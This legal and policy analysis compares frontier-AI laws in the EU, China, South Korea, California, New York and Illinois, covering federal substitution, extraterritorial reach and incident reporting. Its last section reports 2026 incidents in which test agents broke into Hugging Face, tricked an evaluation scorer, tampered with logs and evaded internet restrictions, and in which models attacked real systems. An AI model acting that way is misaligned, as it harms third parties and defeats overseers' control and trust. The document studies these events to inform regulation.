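1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require any report to California.
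2. A developer tells the office that it intends to comply with the federal rule instead.
3. As long as the developer meets the federal standards, California treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules.
4. If the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, the office must revoke the designation.

New York and Illinois use the same basic procedure but differ in what they require and how much they waive:

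| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | Office may designate by regulation | Office may designate by regulation | Agency must designate qualifying rules on its website |
| Extra condition | None | None | Federal rule must require equivalent independent audits |
| What the federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Any duty in the Act |
| Copy of the report to the state | Not required | Required at the same time as the federal report | Not required |

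Illinois has the strictest condition for accepting federal rules in place of its own, but it would accept them for the most duties. A federal rule that covered only incidents could replace the incident reports required in California and New York. In Illinois, the federal law would also have to require equivalent audits, but it could then replace a developer's framework and transparency report as well, to the extent that the developer met equivalent federal standards.

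Suppose all three states had designated a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, and the company had chosen to follow it everywhere. On 13 July it would send one report to the federal government and a copy to New York, instead of reports to four state offices.

The choice is also risky, because a developer that breaks the designated federal rule also breaks the state law. If the company filed its federal report on 14 July, a day late, it would violate SB 53, even though California's own deadline would have given it until 25 July. Opting into a designated federal guidance document, even a voluntary one, would likewise let the state enforce it against the developer.

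Whether any state has designated a federal rule is unconfirmed, and Congress hasn't enacted a reporting duty that a state could designate. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a 72-hour deadline and annual audits, so it might meet even the Illinois conditions. But its sponsors want it to override the state reporting duties, which would leave nothing for a federal report to replace. The substitution provisions would be more useful under a federal law that left the state duties in force.

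## How far each law reaches beyond its borders

Companies train most frontier models in the United States or China, so an EU or South Korean law has to apply to foreign developers to have much effect. How easily it can do so depends on when its duties begin. If they begin when a company offers a model in a country, that country can impose them on any company that wants customers there. If they begin with training, the country needs some power over the developer, the data centre or the chips.

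### An American developer in the European market

The EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (Article 2), and regardless of where they trained the models. The EU can impose duties on foreign providers without having any authority over their facilities, because it can keep their models off its market.

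Suppose a company in Texas decides on 1 February 2027 to train a model there with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It releases the model to American customers on 1 July and to European customers on 1 October. If it planned the European launch from the start, it must notify the Commission by 15 February. The documents required by Article 53 are due on 1 October, three months after the American launch.

If the company planned to sell only in the United States and changed its mind on 1 August, the deadline for notification is less clear. The model passed 10^25 FLOP in March, so two weeks counted literally from then would end before the company had any European plans. It seems more sensible to count from the change of plan, which would make the notice due by 15 August.

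The company also needs an authorised representative in the Union before 1 October. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, the representative must:

- check that the developer has prepared its technical documentation and met its other duties
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's placement on the market
- give the AI Office information on request and cooperate with it
- resign if it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules, and immediately tell the AI Office why

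The representative gives the AI Office a contact in the EU. But the Texan company can notify the Commission in February and wait until the end of September to appoint a representative, so the AI Office may have no local contact during training.

A developer can also become a provider in the EU without dealing with any Europeans. Suppose the Texan company supplies its model only to American customers, and one of them builds it into an app and sells the app in Germany. Under the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), the model counts as being on the EU market and the Texan company is its provider, unless the company excluded that market in "a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into products meant for the EU market.

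If the developer excluded Europe, the app maker becomes the model's provider. It would have to evaluate the model and notify the Commission of it, although it may never have had access to the weights.

### Duties that begin with training

The reporting rules that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have applied only if the United States had jurisdiction over the developer or over the American cloud company whose chips the developer rented. They would not have covered a laboratory in Singapore that used its own chips there, even if it planned to sell the model to Americans a month later.

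This gap mattered less for the United States, which has many of the leading AI laboratories, than it would for most countries. A country with no frontier developers or large data centres would have almost nobody to enforce such a rule against.

The EU's notification duty combines the two approaches, because it can apply before training but depends on the developer's plan to enter the Union market. If the Texan company drops its European plans in April, the Commission loses its basis for further duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the Commission had promised to clarify how duties apply before a model is placed on the market, but that the guidelines do not explain this in any significant detail.

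The laws treat a model that a company trained abroad and hasn't yet offered locally as follows:

| Law | Connection it requires | Duties for a model trained abroad and not yet offered there |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placement on the Union market | Notification if the developer plans to offer it there; others are disputed |
| China, Interim Measures | A service for the mainland public | None |
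| South Korea | An effect on the Korean market or users | Probably none |
| New York, from January 2027 | Development, deployment or operation at least partly in the state | None, unless somebody develops or operates it partly in New York |
| California | Not stated | Probably none for a company without ties to California |

### China and South Korea

China's Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know About China’s New Generative AI Measures* explains that foreign companies serving only users outside China therefore don't have to comply. The same should be true of a Shanghai company that sells only abroad, because coverage depends on where the users are.

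If a foreign service that does reach the mainland breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 lets the regulator notify other agencies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" (AGORA's translation), which would naturally include blocking the service. The law blog Data Protection Report describes this as extraterritorial application. The power works even against a company with no staff or assets in China, because the regulator doesn't have to find the company's owners or collect a fine from them. It can't be used against a model that nobody offers there.

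South Korea's Act has the broadest wording. According to Cooley, it applies to AI systems outside the country if they affect users or markets within it. A foreign developer could affect the Korean market before launch, for example if local companies delay their own products because they expect a better one from that developer. But the Act defines a developer as someone who "develops and provides" AI, so a court would probably not apply the safety duties on that basis alone.

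A foreign company without an office in Korea needs a domestic representative if it meets any of these thresholds, which the International Trade Administration lists:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year

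A company may also need one after being fined for disobeying the ministry's order to suspend a service or correct a violation. The start-up from the earlier examples, with $50 million in revenue, would easily exceed the second threshold if its revenue comes from AI services.

All three thresholds look backwards, so a new company may not need a representative at launch. Take a laboratory without revenue that opens a free chatbot in Korea on 2 November 2026 and has 1.5 million users a day from the start. Averaged over the 92 days from October to December, with zero for the days before launch, that is:

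(60 × 1.5 million) ÷ 92 ≈ 978,000 users a day

The laboratory just misses the threshold. If it still earns nothing in 2027, it won't need a representative until 2028, about 14 months after launch. The EU would require one before launch.

### New York, California and the Constitution

Section 1425 of the New York State Senate's text limits the RAISE Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A model that New Yorkers can use is deployed there, even if its servers are in Virginia. Because of the words "in part", a small amount of work in the state can also meet this condition before release. For example, a developer that trains its model in Texas is still developing it partly in New York if its safety team in Manhattan helps with post-training.

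The clause applies to each model separately. A company could sell one model in New York and keep a stronger one in Virginia. The Act would cover the stronger model only if somebody developed or operated it partly in New York.

California's SB 53 has no clause limiting its territorial reach. Read literally, its definition of a frontier developer includes a company in Toronto that has never had a Californian customer. Courts are unlikely to accept that reading. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court applied the presumption that state statutes don't cover conduct outside California unless the legislature clearly intended them to.

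The US Constitution also limits how far a state's laws can reach. It gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place excessive burdens on interstate trade. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

In the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on the sale of pork from animals kept in very small pens. Farmers elsewhere produce nearly all the pork that Californians eat, and producers argued that the state was in effect regulating farms across the country. The Court refused to hold that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has the practical effect of controlling business elsewhere. But it distinguished an earlier case about a law that directly regulated transactions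 wholly outside the state.

SB 53's transparency report requirement resembles the pork rule, because a company must meet it to serve customers in California. Requiring internal-use summaries from a trading firm with no customers, staff or computers in California would come much closer to regulating conduct wholly outside the state.

The difficult case is a Virginia company that sells one model in California and uses a stronger one only in Virginia. SB 53 requires a large developer to cover its "frontier models" in its framework and summaries, which seems to include both. The company could argue that selling one product in California doesn't give the state authority over everything else it does. California could answer that a stolen or uncontrolled model could harm Californians wherever the company keeps it. *Ross* doesn't settle the point. The question is easier for OpenAI, Anthropic and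 Google because they are based in California, where their managers and many of their engineers work, even when the chips are in another state.

New York's scope clause makes this kind of challenge harder, but the Act's exemption for academic research looks more vulnerable. It covers only colleges and universities "in New York State". A Boston university whose model operates partly in New York would have the same duties as a company, while a New York university doing the same work would have none. *Ross* left this kind of discrimination by location prohibited. A court could extend the exemption instead of striking down the Act. Few universities would be affected in any case, because few can afford to train a frontier model.

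### Delayed and withheld releases

A developer can avoid market-based duties by staying out of the market, and some companies have kept AI products out of the EU for a time. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had received too little information. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

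Both cases show that large companies will accept a delay in Europe when they consider the legal risk too high. They don't show that duties on frontier models drive companies away, because both disputes were mainly about personal data and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, also shows how hard it is to exclude the EU clearly. Meta withheld the rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, but allowed Europeans to use products that other companies built with those models. This would probably not have counted as a clear exclusion under the Commission's later guidelines, because an American app containing the model could still reach European users.

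Withholding a model from Europe protects Europeans from some risks but not others. They can't receive bad medical advice from it, for example, but somebody in another country could still use it to attack a European hospital. The AI Office would then have no model report to consult.

### Open weights and foreign internal use

Developers that publish their models' weights can supply a market without having a seller, a customer or an office there. Uploading a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the EU market, even if another company hosts the files. A Chinese developer that uploads a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore normally has the full set of EU duties.

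Enforcement is harder for general-purpose models than for ordinary goods, where authorities can turn to the importer or the shop. The AI Act has similar roles for AI systems but not for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. If the developer ignores the Commission and has no assets in Europe, no importer has to answer for the model in its place. The Commission could seek to have the files removed from the repository, but not to have every downloaded copy deleted.

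A developer could try to block European downloads, but its licence would then probably not count as free and open-source under the guidelines, which rule out access restrictions that unfairly discriminate by country of origin.

EU law is even less likely to cover internal use abroad. Even Pistillo's argument that internal use can count as placement depends on the company's "own use in the Union", so a company that let its staff in Texas use a new model could still fall outside the law if it kept the model from its Dublin office.

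Article 2 also covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the Union, such as when the Texan staff send a model's work to a client in Munich. That rule refers to systems, so it doesn't by itself trigger the duties for general-purpose models. To impose those duties, the Commission would have to rely on its view that a model is on the market if a company uses it in processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Orrick reports that every example in the guidelines expressly mentions the Union market, but this one doesn't state where the third parties must be. The client in Munich makes the Commission's case plausible. If all the clients were American, the definition of placement would rule it out.

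New York's law could cover some internal use that the EU's cannot, because a model that staff use in a Manhattan office is "operating" in the state even if no one sells it.

### Whether EU rules become a world standard

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. The rules spread when companies follow them everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, or when other governments copy them.

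The first mechanism fits some duties on frontier models well. A developer that has spent $167 million on a training run won't train a second model for Europe. If it tests the model for dangerous capabilities and protects the weights to satisfy the AI Office, customers everywhere benefit. Most leading American developers have signed the EU code, and OpenAI wrote a single framework to cover both the code and SB 53.

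Other duties are easy to confine to Europe. A company can send its model report only to the AI Office, appoint a representative in Dublin, and release its model in Europe three months later than elsewhere, all without changing what an American customer or regulator receives.

It is also hard to tell how much the EU has influenced companies' safety practices, since OpenAI and Anthropic had safety frameworks before the EU code existed. A company that tests its models worldwide may be following its own earlier policy, Californian law or the code.

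The evidence that other governments copy the EU is weaker for frontier models than for AI law in general. South Korea followed the EU in passing a broad AI law, but like California, New York and Illinois, it uses the threshold of 10^26 operations from the 2023 US executive order. None of the four has adopted the EU's most distinctive rule on timing, which requires developers to give notice of a planned model before training it. New York and Illinois copied California rather than the EU.

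It would be better evidence for a Brussels effect if a developer followed the EU code's schedule of tests during training for a model it never meant to offer in Europe. Its European duties wouldn't require those tests, so it would be applying the EU's standard by choice.

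## What the laws required when unreleased models caused incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had never released the main model behind the attack and didn't plan to. California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, and it is doubtful whether the EU AI Act did. Anthropic and OpenAI later disclosed other incidents, which fit the reporting rules even less well.

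### The three cases

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations | OpenAI training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Internal evaluation of a research model, and of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards | Evaluation of Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal test model | Training of an internal research model |
| Event | 8–13 July, with the break-in on 11–13 July | From April | 20 September |
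| Discovery | 19–20 July | 23–24 July | Alert during the run |
| Outsiders told | Hugging Face, 20 July | The testing partner and affected organisations, 27 July | Unconfirmed |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | By 26 September |

It is unconfirmed whether either company told a regulator before it told the public.

In the first case, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's August technical report shows that the company had earlier warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the evaluation, but the on-call responders advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system. It took the system offline and resumed the tests two days later.

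Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

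After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a model had entered real systems in six of them. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. Of the models involved, only the internal test model was clearly unreleased, because Anthropic doesn't say whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were already on sale when the tests took place.

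The September incident was much smaller. An agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) identifies the model as an internal research model. OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, its second training pause in two months.

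### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53's reporting duty doesn't depend on release. It covers any frontier model, so an unreleased one counts if its training took more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the compute used for either is unconfirmed. If the research model did pass the threshold, the attack was reportable only if it fell into one of these categories:

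1. *Somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.* Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face attack, and the agents broke into another company's systems rather than stealing a model.
2. *A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.* SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The known damage was far smaller.
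3. *The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.* OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents for several days, but without an injury this doesn't count.
4. *A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.* This must happen outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. No injury or damage is necessary.

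Only the deception category could plausibly cover the attack. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal commentary from July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found each of its conditions uncertain. They noted that public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evaluation measured hacking ability, so it probably wasn't a test designed to produce deception. Arnold and Llerena considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the attack caused limited financial damage and no physical injury, and almost any improvement in a model's capabilities raises the potential harm.

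Evidence published in late August strengthens the case for deception. In a post summarising the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents worked for days to trick the evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The agents also bypassed the restrictions that kept them off the internet, which counts as evading a control even if, as OpenAI could argue, fooling a scorer is only cheating on a test.

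Whether the attack met the last condition, demonstrating a greater risk of catastrophe, remains open. SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and the agents did both. An incident can qualify without causing a catastrophe, so limited damage shouldn't decide the question. Based on the August evidence, the attack plausibly qualifies, though no court has interpreted the definition. If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August.

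The state had reached the opposite conclusion before that evidence appeared. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Whether the office reconsidered after 26 August is unconfirmed.

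Legislators had deliberately narrowed the definition of an incident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one change to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". A reporting law with that limit gives the state little early warning, because it would usually learn of deaths or a billion dollars of damage without a report.

The Anthropic incidents are easier to classify. SB 53 seems not to require a report, because they caused no known injury or catastrophic damage and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was probably real, but it was harming a third party rather than deceiving Anthropic. The September incident probably didn't require a report either. The agent circumvented a control during training, but a few exchanges with a chatbot hardly show an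 increased risk of catastrophe.

New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their laws wouldn't have produced a different result if they had been in force.

### The EU duty before a model is on the market

It is unresolved whether Article 55's duty to report serious incidents can apply to a model that has not been placed on the market, such as OpenAI's research model.

Article 2(8) excludes testing before placement, though one argument for an early duty is that Recital 115 mentions serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use. OpenAI also never intended to release this model, so even a reading that includes future providers probably wouldn't make OpenAI its provider. Pistillo argues that internal use can amount to placement, but this would require use in the Union. The exemptions for internal processes and scientific research could also apply, because only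 a small number of employees used the model, for internal research.

Part of the attack could fall under the Act because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a model customers can buy, although the version in the evaluation had fewer safeguards. According to OpenAI's report, one agent using the model ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied rows from private datasets. If OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the Union market, its duties as a provider covered the model's whole life cycle, which arguably includes internal tests after release. Otherwise, a provider could avoid reporting an attack by a model it sells just because its own staff were running it, which would be odd.

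The incident must also be "serious", which the Act defines by harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It is unclear whether a break-in with limited damage qualifies. The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, explicitly includes serious cybersecurity breaches. On that basis, OpenAI's first report on GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack was due by 25 July, five days after it learned of its models' involvement. Its blog post of 21 July wouldn't replace a report to the AI Office, and it is unconfirmed whether OpenAI filed one.

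The same reasoning could apply to Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 if Anthropic had released them in the Union before the tests. The September incident doesn't seem to have caused harm that counts as serious under the Act. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model, so it will presumably never reach the market.

South Korea's safety duties probably didn't apply, because the ministry had said in January that no model met the criteria. China's incident rules would apply only if the agents had affected a network in China.

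### Investigations and the lawsuit

The European Commission began making formal requests for information in late August, and later asked both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It could ask about the same events to supervise models already on the market, so its questions don't show that it considers unreleased models covered. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has taken a position on this.

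An official confirmed on 30 September that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories over potential dangers to consumers. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls the investigation the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. The FTC relies on its general powers, so it doesn't need a frontier AI law. Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, have also asked OpenAI for information about the attack.

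California has gone furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for public nuisance on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

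Bonta wants a court to order monitoring and secure test environments and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a fifth of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The court could count many more violations, but the order would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties would, because it could impose duties during testing that SB 53 doesn't contain.

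In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This wording describes the Hugging Face attack much better than the present definition does. But only the developer would learn of such conduct unless legislators also made it reportable.

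### Whether duties should begin before release

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued for oversight of how companies use AI internally. It warned that a company might lose control of its AI by letting an unreliable model help with AI research, or that a few people might use advanced models to gain power unnoticed. Both can happen without a model being released. The 2026 incidents support the broader claim that unreleased models can harm outsiders, but they don't show that either of Apollo's scenarios is likely.

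The incidents also show that a rule on internal use may be too narrow. The July attacks happened during evaluations, and the September incident happened during training. SB 1047's duty to assess risks before using a model exempted both evaluation and training, as did the first version of New York's law. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack because its duties had several triggers. He has a point about the security and shutdown measures, which the bill required before training. But the separate risk assessment was required only before internal use, so it wouldn't have been due for a model that OpenAI was only testing.

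Arnold and Llerena want laws to give governments more information about unreleased models. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even when these cause no injury. An agency could adjust the list as it learned which events mattered. They suggest that where a quick report would get in the way of containing an incident, the law could require only a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem.

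Requiring a company to secure its test environment, or to report a break-in afterwards, doesn't stop it from running the test. The objection that such duties would interfere with research applies more to requiring permission for each test, which might lead companies to run fewer tests and know less about their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, switched off some safeguards in their tests to measure what the models could really do. Arnold and Llerena see a related problem in laws that require companies to report risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them, because a company can then report less by assessing less. California's duty to submit summaries of risk from internal use has this weakness.

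Companies also have good reasons to keep some details confidential, such as unrepaired security flaws. The METR investigation suggests that this problem is manageable. OpenAI removed some material from the published report, but the investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, none of it was important to their conclusions. Too much secrecy also causes problems. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict sharing information about internal use, so a warning that matters for national security could stay in a state office that can't act on it.

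Evidence from early in development is often hard to interpret. OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before July but didn't recognise how serious they were, and a regulator might not have done better. Models also cheat on tests so often that reporting every case would make the important ones hard to find. This is a good argument for a narrower reporting trigger, such as unauthorised access to somebody else's system. That trigger would have covered all three of Anthropic's incidents without requiring reports on the other 141,000 runs. Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

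Verification is the hardest problem, because even the companies didn't know what their models had done. Anthropic found incidents from April only when it searched its records in late July. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity and was analysing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). Few regulators could repeat this review, which was using about 7,000 chips at a cost of over $500,000 a day and which OpenAI expected could last for months.

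Outside investigators can check selected parts of an incident, but METR acknowledges that fully investigating its causes could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose what investigators could examine. Greenblatt gives the period they could examine as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warnings in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A regulator would need those facts to decide whether a developer had broken a duty during testing, so a law that relied on outside investigators would have to let the regulator set their scope.
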